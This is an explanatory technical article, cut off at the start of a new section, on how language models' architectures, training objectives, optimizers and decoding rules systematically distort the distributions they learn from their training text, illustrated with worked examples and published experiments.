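# How the inductive biases of language models distort what they learn from their training text

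## What it means for a model to misrepresent its training text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large body of writing, the corpus, adjusting the network's internal numbers until it gives high probability to what the corpus contains. The program can then write by repeatedly drawing a small piece of text from its own probabilities. If training worked perfectly, the output would have the same statistics as the kind of writing in the corpus, but in practice it differs. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) found that the models it tested gave too little probability to rare but well-formed sentences and too much to garbled ones. Models can also get stuck repeating a passage endlessly. Some of these differences are accidents of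 a single training run, but others recur in every run because the design of the network and the training procedure make some patterns easier to learn than others.

Measuring such a departure usually requires reading the model's probabilities directly. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) note in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text from models, that companies selling access to models increasingly withhold these probabilities, partly for security. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small or openly released models and may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

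### Tokens, log loss and KL divergence

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far (the context), the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The softmax never yields an exact zero, so every token, however absurd, has some chance of coming next.

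These next-token probabilities fix the probability of a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, one multiplies them along the text, where the upright bar means "given":

P(w₁ w₂ w₃ …) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × …

Suppose a source writes two-word weather notes using only the words "sun" and "rain". The first word is equally likely to be either. After "sun", the source writes "sun" again with probability 0.75 and "rain" with probability 0.25; after "rain", both have probability 0.5. A model gives the first word the correct probabilities but gives each possible second word probability 0.5 regardless of the first. The chain rule gives the following probabilities for the four possible notes.

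| Text | Target distribution | Learned distribution |
|---|---|---|
| sun sun | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| sun rain | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| rain sun | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| rain rain | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The target distribution gives the probability of each possible text under the process that generated the training text. The learned distribution gives the probability that the trained model assigns to each text.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training on the corpus, minimizes the log loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The weather model gives every note a probability of 0.25, so its log loss is 2 bits per note. A model with exactly the right probabilities would score 1.906 bits. No model can do better on this source, because the remaining uncertainty (the entropy) belongs to the source itself. The gap of 0.094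 bits is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of the model from the target:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P is the target, Q is the model, and the sum runs over all texts x. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Nobody knows the entropy of a real language, so researchers can measure a model's log loss on new text but cannot say how much of that loss is divergence.

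Aboulalaâ shows that the divergence over whole texts is the sum of the divergences in each context, weighted by how often that context occurs. The weather model is wrong in only one context, after "sun", where its divergence is 0.189 bits. Half of all notes begin with "sun", which gives the total of 0.094 bits. If only one note in a hundred began that way, the same mistake would add 0.0019 bits.

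The divergence is also asymmetric. A model that gives zero probability to a text that occurs has infinite log loss, whereas giving probability to texts that never occur raises the loss only by leaving less for the texts that do.

### n-grams, inductive bias and distortion

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and n-gram statistics are the frequencies of such runs. The 2-gram "sun sun" makes up 37.5% of the notes from the weather source and 25% of those the model would write. Counting n-grams requires only the two bodies of text, so researchers can do it even without access to probabilities.

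A corpus is a finite sample from the target distribution. A model that simply adopted the corpus's frequencies, an option Aboulalaâ raises, would give probability zero to every text absent from the corpus, and almost all possible texts are absent. A useful model has to generalize, and the data do not determine how. Suppose that a corpus contains "red red", "blue blue" and "green green". A rule that repeats the last word and a memorized list of the three pairs fit this corpus equally well, with the same log loss, but given the new word "yellow", only the rule predicts a second "yellow". Inductive bias is whatever in a model's architecture or training makes some generalizations more likely to emerge than others that fit the data equally well. Without it, a model could do nothing with new text. Where the bias does not match the language, the model will tend to err in the direction of the bias.

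A distortion is a systematic difference between the distribution a model learns and the target distribution. Unlike random error, it recurs in the same direction across training runs with fresh samples and new random initializations.

A model misrepresents its training text when what it learns differs from the text, whether or not the text is accurate about the world. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites work by Paik and colleagues on models biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas seldom mention the colour. If that explanation is right, the error comes from the corpus, and a model could match the text perfectly and still be wrong about bananas.

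### Five reasons for a mismatch

Generated text can differ from the training text for at least five reasons, and a different comparison isolates each of them.

| Reason | How it produces a difference | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | The corpus misses or misstates rare patterns by chance | Known true probabilities, with growing amounts of training text |
| Training objective | The loss makes some errors cheap and others expensive | Same data and network, different loss |
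| Architecture and optimizer | The network cannot represent some distributions, or training does not reach them | Same data, different models |
| Decoding rule | The rule for picking tokens alters the model's probabilities | Same model, different decoding |
| Fine-tuning after pretraining | Later training pursues another goal | Base model against tuned model |

The first and third reasons are easy to confuse, since both leave a model with wrong probabilities. Aboulalaâ points out that the target distribution generally lies outside the set that a given network can express. Even with unlimited data, training could then at best reach the distribution in that set nearest to the target in KL divergence. More text therefore reduces the error due to chance gaps but not the error due to the network's limits. Observing this remaining error requires a source with known probabilities, such as the artificial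 languages of LeBrun and colleagues, in which the error shrank with more training text and then levelled off.

The training objective differs from the other items on the list because it would cause no distortion with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, since log loss reaches its minimum only at the target. When the fit has to be imperfect, the objective determines which imperfect fit training favors. Welleck and colleagues report two rival hypotheses about why models give too much probability to implausible tokens. Hewitt and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which penalizes near-zero probabilities for tokens that do occur so heavily that the model learns to overrate unlikely tokens. (Welleck and colleagues call this mode-seeking; the more usual term, which Aboulalaâ uses, is mass-covering.) Finlayson and colleagues attribute it to the network's last layer, which summarizes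 the context in a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers and computes each token's score from this list and the token's own list of the same length. Because there are many more tokens than numbers in the list, the network cannot produce every combination of next-token probabilities across contexts. Both hypotheses predict too much probability on bad tokens, so inspecting the output cannot distinguish them. Testing them requires changing either the loss or the network while keeping the other fixed.

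Decoding is the rule that turns probabilities into text, and it is the cheapest of the five to test because nobody has to retrain anything. Drawing each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it reproduces the learned distribution. The other common rules do not:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.
- Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. Values of T below 1 sharpen them, and greedy decoding is the limit as T goes to 0.
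- Truncation sets the least probable tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose a model has learned the weather source perfectly and has just written "sun". With plain sampling, it writes "sun" again 75% of the time. This rises to 90% at temperature 0.5, and to 100% with top-p at 0.7 or with greedy decoding. A researcher who counted 2-grams in output from these last three settings would find a large excess of "sun sun", caused entirely by the decoding method and not by what the model learned.

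### A perfect model that repeats itself forever

Repetition loops, in which a model writes the same or nearly the same passage over and over, are not necessarily evidence that the model learned badly.

A loop in a model's output does not by itself prove a learning error, because the decoding rule can cause it. For example, suppose a source uses only four sentences. After any sentence, it repeats that sentence with probability 0.4 and writes each of the other three with probability 0.2. A model that learns these probabilities exactly has zero KL divergence from the source. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next sentence, so the model repeats its first sentence forever. Sampling from the same model reproduces the source's behavior. The sentence changes 60% of the time, and a given sentence starts an unbroken run of ten about once in 3,800 tries (0.4⁹).

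The example is simpler than real models because each sentence depends only on the one before, a simplification that *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) makes for single words. It also keeps the 0.4 fixed, whereas *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that in real models a sentence usually becomes more probable once it has appeared. Whether that rise reflects the corpus or the network is a separate question that requires probabilities to answer.

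Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves that greedy decoding must end in a cycle whatever the model's parameters, provided that its context is limited and it never emits a token that ends the text. The number of possible contexts is finite, so one of them must eventually recur. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same text then follows again. Pakniyat concludes that repetitive looping is a direct consequence of this finiteness, but finiteness alone does not seem to explain the loops people see in practice. The proof only guarantees a cycle no longer than the total number of contexts. The small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024, which makes about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full contexts. The loops in *Learning to Break the Loop*, by contrast, were often a single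 sentence long and began within 200 tokens.

A perfect model's single most probable text, which greedy decoding only approximates, can also be bad. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a corpus in which a small share of examples contain one of ten junk outputs. If the task is to translate a short sentence with 20 equally good translations, a good translation remains the most probable output as long as the junk share stays below one third. If the task is to write an abstract for a scientific paper, with perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, the junk share has to stay below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Above that, a junk text is more probable than any single good abstract, because the good abstracts split their probability among so many versions, even if a sampler would almost never produce the junk. In the paper's opposite example, writers misspell each word with probability one in ten.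 A perfect model that samples 100-word stories then makes ten mistakes per story on average, but its most probable story has none.

Sometimes, though, a greedy loop does reveal an error. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes training data made of walks through a network of points, where each step makes progress with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A model with exactly these probabilities would always make progress under greedy decoding and reach the goal. At one fork, however, the right path is hard to learn. A model that predicts from its current position alone, and has not learned which of n exits is correct, divides the 0.7 among them. With three exits, each gets about 0.23, which is less than the 0.3 for going back, so the greedy walk circles between the start and the fork. Whether a loop reveals an error in the model therefore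 depends on whether correct probabilities would also produce it under the same decoding rule.

### What a low average can hide

Language has a heavy tail of very many texts that are each rare but together carry much of the probability. LeBrun and colleagues compare two strings that have probably never occurred in any sample of English: a sentence about a pond in a city park filled with Diet Coke, and a line of half-English gibberish. The first is far more probable, and a good model should reflect that, but both have a corpus count of zero, so counts alone can't distinguish them.

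The standard measure of a language model's quality is the log loss on text held back from training, or its exponential, the perplexity. It is an average, and LeBrun and colleagues object that it does not show whether the probability of any individual text is right. Suppose a class of texts makes up 1% of a language, and a model halves the probability of every text in the class and raises the probabilities of all other texts in proportion. This systematic distortion adds less than 0.003 bits per text to the log loss.

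Held-out text comes from the same source as the training text, so it contains few or none of the strings that the source would hardly ever write. If a model gives such strings too much probability, the held-out loss reflects this only indirectly, through slightly lower probability on everything else. Aboulalaâ assumes for illustration that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. If the source would never write those tokens there, the misplaced probability adds 0.044 bits per token to the loss. Yet a sample of 500 tokens has about a one in four million chance of avoiding them all, and a single bad token can spoil the text after it, since the model treats that token as part of the context. Aboulalaâ therefore regards truncation as a correction for a poor fit in the tail.

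Because the entropy of real language is unknown, even a large total error may go unnoticed. A log loss of 3 bits per token could come from an excellent model of an unpredictable language or a mediocre model of a more predictable one.

### When the corpus is no longer the target

Everything so far assumes that a model should match its training text. That holds for a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further. Most people use models that have been trained further, and Wagner and Abend argue that these models serve a different purpose. They distinguish distribution estimation, which aims to give every output the probability it has in the data, from response prediction, which aims to return one good output.

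Estimating a probability and guessing an outcome can require different answers. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, a perfect estimator gives heads a probability of 0.6. Someone who has to guess the next toss does best by always saying heads, which is right 60% of the time; guessing heads on a random 60% of tosses would be right only 52% of the time. Wagner and Abend apply this to language. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the model's probability for "are" should resemble its frequency in the corpus. If a user instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the right answer is always the most common continuation. On Wagner and Abend's reading, one should therefore expect the model's probabilities to differ between the two cases. Hu and Levy, in a 2023 study, expected a good model to give identical probabilities in both and counted the gap as a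 failing.

Later training moves the target in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same log loss but swaps the corpus for a collection of helpful responses to instructions. Reinforcement learning then scores single outputs with a reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Welleck and colleagues give the distribution that this procedure aims at:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

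Here p is the model before this step, r is the reward for output y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model assigns two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The ideal tuned model then gives the first answer a probability of 0.92 when β is 0.5, and more than 0.9999 when β is 0.1. Neither figure matches the corpus, but this mismatch is not a distortion in the sense defined above.

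Wagner and Abend's work is a position paper. They reason about what tuned models ought to do but do not measure how far real ones do it, and because of the penalty term, many tuned models will fall somewhere between the two jobs. Yoshida and colleagues did test real models, searching for the single most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions in LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and in two tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Guanaco. That response was empty in 70.7% of cases for the base model, 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. The paper attributes the lower figures to tuning data that always contained a full reply. The comparison is imperfect because the base model was given a prompt format made for Alpaca, but anyone who had examined only Guanaco would still have badly misjudged what the base model learned in pretraining.

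Using a base model does not entirely remove the problem. Wagner and Abend observe that a predictor's concentrated probabilities are also correct for a base model if the relevant part of its corpus consists of predictions, such as answers to quiz questions. A clean test of what pretraining distorts should therefore give a base model ordinary text to continue and omit the question.

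## What theory predicts will be easy or hard to learn

A network can fail to learn the target distribution because no setting of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would produce it, or because training does not find a setting that would. Proofs about what a network can represent concern only the first cause.

### Representing an n-gram model and learning one

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from layers of attention. For each position in the text, a layer computes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that are also computed from the text. A layer usually contains several attention heads, each of which computes its own average.

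An n-gram model is a source in which the next token depends only on the n−1 tokens before it. The weather source of the previous section is a 2-gram model. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that for any n-gram model there is a transformer with exactly the same probabilities. One construction uses n−1 heads, each attending to a different one of the n−1 preceding tokens, so the network has all the tokens that determine the next-token probabilities. Another uses n−1 layers instead of n−1 heads. The proof needs heads that can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero. Attention in ordinary transformers always gives every position some weight, and Svete and Cotterell leave that case for separate treatment.

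In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether training finds such a network. They generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 training strings from each, and estimated the KL divergence between each source and the model trained on it. In some sources, every history (the preceding n−1 symbols) had its own arbitrary next-symbol probabilities. In others, a shared formula computed the probabilities from features of the symbols, so similar histories led to similar predictions. Their baselines were classic counting methods, which tally what followed each history and then smooth the tallies so that unseen continuations get some probability. The divergences for n = 6 were as follows.

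| Symbols in the alphabet | Arbitrary, counting | Arbitrary, transformer | Shared, counting | Shared, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.04 | 67.06 | 2.36 | 4.63 |
| 12 | 17.34 | 77.95 | 2.45 | 2.80 |
| 16 | 50.35 | 86.38 | 3.11 | 3.68 |

Eight symbols give 8⁵ = 32,768 possible histories. The counting methods came close to the source even when the probabilities were arbitrary, so the data contained enough information, but the transformers failed to extract it. They may have failed partly because they were too small. The theorem guarantees that some transformer fits the source, but that transformer may have to be larger than those in the experiment.

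On larger sources with shared structure the ranking reversed. At n = 12 with 256 symbols, the divergence was 89.90 for counting and 33.99 for transformers. A counting method will almost never encounter the same run of 11 symbols twice, whereas a transformer can apply what it learned from similar runs. A small neural network built specifically for n-grams did better than either, at 11.20. Transformers thus seem biased toward regularities that hold across many contexts, which makes them do badly where each context follows its own arbitrary pattern. Much of grammar presumably consists of shared regularities, while idioms and proper names may be more arbitrary.

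### Sensitivity, or how many inputs matter at once

A more precise theory of what transformers find hard concerns Boolean functions, which take a string of n bits and return one of two answers. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would change the answer if one flipped them one at a time. The average over all inputs is the average sensitivity:

s(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of bits i for which flipping bit i of x changes f(x))

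Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is even, and majority, which asks whether ones outnumber zeros, already differ on three bits.

| Input | Sensitivity of parity | Sensitivity of majority |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 111 | 3 | 0 |
| Each of the other six | 3 | 2 |
| Average over all eight | 3 | 1.5 |

Flipping any bit of an input changes its parity. Flipping a bit of 110 changes its majority value only if that bit is a one. The gap in sensitivity between parity and majority widens with input length. At 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101 and majority only about 8. A function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at any length.

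Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes. They trained both on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. The data therefore favored no particular way of labeling new strings, so differences in how the networks labeled them reflect inductive bias. Both kinds of network fitted the training data perfectly, but the transformers learned less sensitive functions. Even before training, transformers with parameters drawn at random from a wide range were much more likely than LSTMs to compute a low-sensitivity function, although the gap was small under the initialization that developers normally use.

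Given 30,000 examples of parity over 40 bits, LSTMs learned the rule and transformers did not. When only four of the 40 bits counted towards the parity, transformers learned the rule, even with up to 20% of the training labels wrong, while LSTMs memorized the training set and stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the transformers' success. Two of their results also went against their hypothesis. The two networks performed alike on versions of the sparse tasks with strings of varying length, and on two sets of film reviews the transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs.

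Parity is hard for transformers because attention averages. In an average over n positions, one changed bit among many moves the result by an amount of order 1/n, and parity requires every such change to reverse the answer. The network therefore has to amplify tiny differences. Its means of doing so is layer normalization, a step that divides a position's list of numbers by their standard deviation and so magnifies differences when that deviation is small. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that

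C × E[B²] ≥ s(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

where B is the amplification by layer normalization, E is the average over all inputs, C is a constant that grows with the size of the parameters, and H is the number of heads. For parity, s(f) = n and the right-hand side grows without limit as the strings get longer, so a network needs larger and larger parameters or more and more amplification. For majority and the first bit the right-hand side stays small.

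Strong amplification makes the network fragile. Hahn and Rofin take a network with outputs of +1 and −1 and nudge all its parameters by a tiny amount in a random direction. They prove that, for long enough inputs, the mean squared change in the output is at least s(f)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width of the network. For parity this is close to 1, the same change as replacing every answer with an uninformative 0. For majority the bound goes to zero as inputs get longer. Parameter settings that compute parity on long strings are therefore isolated, which leaves training only a tiny region to find. Hahn and Rofin also suppose, based on other work, that training tends to find solutions that tolerate small nudges. If so, it should favor functions of low sensitivity even when the data come from a sensitive one.

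Their experiments support this. The fragility of transformers trained on parity rose steadily as the input grew from 4 to 30 bits, while for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In another test, they drew random functions of 10 bits, trained a transformer on between 128 and 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and had it label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was larger when the training set was smaller. This is a small example of distortion, since the errors on unseen inputs all tend toward lower sensitivity.

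The difficulty disappears if the network can write down intermediate results. Parity then becomes a chain of steps that each depend on only two inputs, the next bit and the running answer. Hahn and Rofin found low fragility with this approach even at lengths of around 300. A corpus that includes the intermediate steps should therefore be much easier to learn from than one that gives only the results.

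An artificial example shows how such a bias could affect a language model. Suppose each text in the source consists of 20 random bits followed by their parity. A model that has not learned parity gives both values of the last bit a probability of 0.5. Its KL divergence is only 1 bit per text, or less than 0.05 bits per token, yet half of the texts it generates could never come from the source. Counting n-grams would not reveal this error, because any 20 of the 21 bits are independent and uniformly random. The next section describes experiments on divisibility by 3, which is a similarly sensitive property.

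Noise in the data can make sensitive patterns even harder to learn. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) extends the argument from wrong labels to wrong inputs, claiming that the low-sensitivity bias leaves transformers less able to learn Boolean functions when some input bits are corrupted. Some of the difficulty comes from the data. If each bit has a 10% chance of being flipped, the first bit still matches its true value 90% of the time, but the parity of ten noisy bits matches the true parity only about 55% of the time. A corpus with typing errors and garbled passages gives weaker evidence for sensitive patterns than for simple ones, whatever the architecture, and a transformer's bias adds to the disadvantage.

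Hahn and Rofin's theorems cover transformers that give a single answer and can look at the whole input at once. Language models instead predict every token from the ones before it, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply there. Their results also describe the set of good solutions, not how training reaches them. Natural language may be mostly insensitive anyway. For example, Bhattamishra and colleagues note that often only a few words matter in judging whether a review is positive.

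### What the last layer cannot express

Each token's score comes from two lists of d numbers: the hidden state h(c), which summarizes the context c, and the token's own list w(x). The network multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products, and the softmax then gives

P(x | c) = exp(h(c)·w(x)) / Z(c)

Here Z(c) is the sum of the exponentials over all tokens. Taking logarithms gives

log P(x | c) = h(c)·w(x) − log Z(c)

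These values form a table with one row for each context and one column for each token. A table's rank is the smallest number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. The scores h(c)·w(x) form a table of rank at most d, because every row is a combination of the same d underlying rows. Subtracting log Z(c) shifts each row by a constant, which can raise the rank by at most 1. The table of log-probabilities therefore has a rank of at most d + 1, whatever the rest of the network does. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must be wrong in at least one context. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved this result and named the problem in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*.

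An example with d = 1 and three tokens shows the constraint. Suppose that in a spring context "sun" is twice as likely as "rain", and "rain" is twice as likely as "snow". To match these ratios, the model must give the three tokens equally spaced numbers. Its ratio of "sun" to "rain" must then equal its ratio of "rain" to "snow" in every other context too. If a summer context makes "sun" four times as likely as "rain", the model also has to make "rain" four times as likely as "snow", even if the two are equally unlikely in the source and however much text it trains on.

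Real hidden states are much longer (4,096 numbers in LLaMA-7B, according to Hahn and Rofin), but they still have far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates the theorem and notes that contexts vary so much that the true rank can be extremely high. Yang and colleagues could only present this as a hypothesis, because the true probabilities of natural language are unknown.

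They tested it indirectly by replacing the single softmax with a weighted average of several, which removes the limit on rank. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the ordinary model had d = 400 and a measured rank of 400, while the mixture reached 9,981. On the larger 1B Word dataset, the mixture lowered test perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10, a reduction of about 0.21 bits per word. The improvement could have come from the extra machinery rather than the higher rank, so they also built a model that mixes hidden states before a single softmax. This model had the same number of parameters as the mixture of softmaxes but was still subject to the rank limit. It had higher perplexity than the mixture of softmaxes on the Penn Treebank (57.55 against 55.97) and on a second dataset (65.98 against 63.33). The mixture of softmaxes brought no gain when predicting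 single characters, where the vocabulary is small enough that rank is not an obstacle. These results are good evidence that the bottleneck hurt the LSTM models of 2017. It is unclear how much it hurts a current transformer with a hidden state ten times as long, partly because a table of high rank can still lie close to one of low rank.

The softmax also cannot give a token a probability of exactly zero, however large d is. Making one token a million times less likely than another takes a difference of 13.8 between their scores, and a probability of zero would take an infinite difference. Yang and colleagues assume that all true probabilities are positive, so their theorem does not cover cases where the true probability is zero.

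### When cutting off unlikely tokens works

Truncation sets some probabilities to zero after training, from outside the network. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, justified it by observing that the low-probability tail was unreliable in the models of the time. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why truncation should work. Suppose the model never underestimates the log-probability of any token by more than δ (in natural logarithms). Then all tokens other than x keep at least a fraction e^(−δ) of their true probability. Because probabilities sum to 1, the model can overestimate x by at most 1 − e^(−δ). A token that the source would never write has a true probability of zero, so the model gives it at most 1 − e^(−δ), and truncation removes it if it discards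 every token at or below that threshold.

If the model sometimes gives a token only 1/1.05 of its true probability, the threshold must be 4.8% to guarantee safety, which also removes every legitimate token with a lower probability. For a threshold of 0.1% to be safe, the model must never underestimate a token by more than about 0.1% of its true probability. The theorem explains why truncation can work in principle, but real models seem unlikely to meet its condition at the thresholds people use.

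Finlayson and colleagues also use the bottleneck to find suspicious tokens without relying on a threshold alone. If training has found the best possible hidden state for a context, no change to the hidden state could reduce the model's remaining errors. This limits which true distributions are compatible with the model's output. In their toy example, with three tokens and d = 1, the model gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Assuming that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's figure, the true distribution could be 0, 0.70 and 0.30. The first token might therefore be impossible, whereas the third must be possible, and no threshold could reject the first and keep the third because the model gives the first a higher probability.

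They tested this on four sizes of GPT-2. When each method used its best overall setting, none won consistently across sizes. With settings closer to greedy decoding, their method beat an otherwise identical threshold method at all four sizes on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. For the largest model, the score rose from 87.1 to 89.6. Human judges barely distinguished the two, preferring the new method 48% to 47% in one comparison and 43% to 38% in another. The scores improved as the researchers used more information about the last layer, which suggests that the bottleneck causes some of the misplaced probability but doesn't show how much.

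Developers have mostly ignored the bottleneck since 2017, and their models have improved anyway. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that routine truncation hides the damage. If they are right, the damage would appear in sampling without truncation and in measured probabilities, but much less in the text users see.

### Why log loss spreads probability over bad text

A small example shows how the log loss can make a model give some tokens too much probability, as Hewitt and colleagues argue it does. Suppose a source writes only "sun sun" and "rain rain", each half the time. A limited model has only one adjustable number, q, which is the probability it gives to "sun" whether it is predicting the first word or the second, regardless of context.

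| q | Log loss (bits per text) | Share of output that the source never writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 3.47 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 6.66 | 2% |
| 1 | infinite | 0% |

The log loss is lowest at q = 0.5, where half of what the model writes is "sun rain" or "rain sun". At q = 1 the model writes only texts that the source could have written, but it gives "rain rain" a probability of zero, so the log loss is infinite. The reverse divergence, D(Q‖P), is lowest at q = 1 or q = 0, because it is infinite when the model writes impossible texts but can stay finite when the model omits real ones. Under either objective, a model that could make the second word depend on the first would learn to write both of the real texts and none of the impossible ones.

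Similarly, when a network fails to tell two contexts apart, it minimizes log loss by giving both the average of their true distributions. Yang and colleagues give the example of "north", which often precedes "Korea" in international news but rarely does in a textbook on American history. If the true probability of "Korea" after "north" were 40% in the news and 0% in the textbook, and the two contexts were equally common, a model that used only the word "north" would minimize its loss by predicting 20% in both. It would then underestimate the probability of "Korea" in the news and overestimate it in the textbook. Yang and colleagues saw this tendency in their baseline model, which often made similar predictions after the same word whatever the earlier context.

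Truncation works when the misplaced probability is spread thinly over many tokens, each less likely than the good ones. It can't fix the weather example, where the wrong second word has a probability of 0.5, the same as the right one, or the case in the textbook, where "Korea" has 20%. Only a model that distinguishes the contexts better would help there.

### Rare tokens and the optimizer

Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps. Under plain gradient descent, each step is proportional to the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each parameter. A rare token contributes little to the average loss, so the parameters that matter only for that token change slowly.

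Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a simplified problem in which each token k has one parameter and a frequency πₖ. After t steps with step size α, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

(1 − απₖ)ᵗ

If one token makes up 10% of the text and another 0.01%, a step size of 10 removes the frequent token's error in a single step but leaves the rare token with 37% of its error after 1,000 steps. A much larger step size would make training unstable. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This roughly cancels the effect of frequency, so the parameters for rare and frequent tokens change at similar speeds.

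Kunstner and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten. To check that frequency was responsible, they added about 10,000 artificial classes, with five images each, to a standard dataset of handwritten digits on which both optimizers do well. Gradient descent then stalled on the half of the data made up of rare classes. The gap between the optimizers remained when every step used the full dataset, so it was not caused by small batches missing the rare classes. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent. They do not claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage, and they can construct imbalanced data on which gradient descent learns every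 class quickly.

Developers normally use Adam or a variant, so this mechanism should distort current models less than the experiment with gradient descent might suggest. In the simplified problem, the distortion would also shrink with longer training, because the error on every token eventually goes to zero.

Weight decay can cause a more lasting distortion. This common technique pulls all parameters slightly towards zero throughout training, mainly to keep training stable. In a simplified problem like the one above, suppose the right value of each parameter is 1 and the loss includes a penalty of strength λ on its square. Each parameter then settles at πₖ / (πₖ + λ). With λ = 0.001, this is 0.99 for the 10% token and 0.09 for the 0.01% token. Further training doesn't change these values, because the penalty is equally strong for both parameters, while the pull from the data towards the right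 value is proportional to the token's frequency.

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, looked for the effect by training transformers of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. They compared the usual average loss with a balanced loss that counts every type of token equally, however rare. As weight decay rose from 0 to 1, the average loss went from 0.051 to 0.068, while the balanced loss went from 0.066 to 0.163, so most of the damage did not show in the average. At a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, the figures were only 0.052 and 0.070.

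Pinto and colleagues measured the loss on the same reviews they used for training, which the models had nearly memorized, predicting about 99% of the tokens correctly. The result therefore shows that weight decay makes rare tokens harder to memorize, but not that it worsens the model's probabilities for rare tokens in new text. The smaller models made some 25 passes through 25,000 reviews, whereas large language models typically see most of their text only about once. Pinto and colleagues also used a different optimizer from the one in the simplified problem. Theirs was AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so the formula above gives the intuition but does not predict how their models behave.

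### Why theory does not rank the causes

These results do not show which effect is largest in a trained language model. The softmax theorem guarantees an error in some context but gives no minimum size for it. The bound on sensitive functions holds for very long inputs, and it is unknown how often natural text requires such functions. The experiments do measure effect sizes, but on scales that cannot be converted into one another: perplexity on new text for the bottleneck, training loss for the optimizer and weight decay, and divergence from an artificial source for n-gram models.

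The predictions also overlap. Suppose a model gives a rare word half its true probability in some context. Weight decay may have held down the word's score, or training may have ended before the model had learned such a rare token. The last layer may be unable to raise the word's probability here without raising it in other contexts. The word may also depend on a combination of earlier words that the network never learned to detect. The measured probability is consistent with all four explanations. Training a second model with a larger hidden state would test whether the last layer is the limit, but the second model would usually be a bigger network overall, which may also learn rare tokens faster and pick up more complicated dependencies.

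## Experiments in which the true probabilities are known

A researcher who builds the source of the training text can compute the true probability of every text it might produce, train a model on samples from it, and compare the model's probabilities with the true ones. Researchers have done this with a neural network trained on web text, with number words, and with random n-gram models.

### A language model as the language

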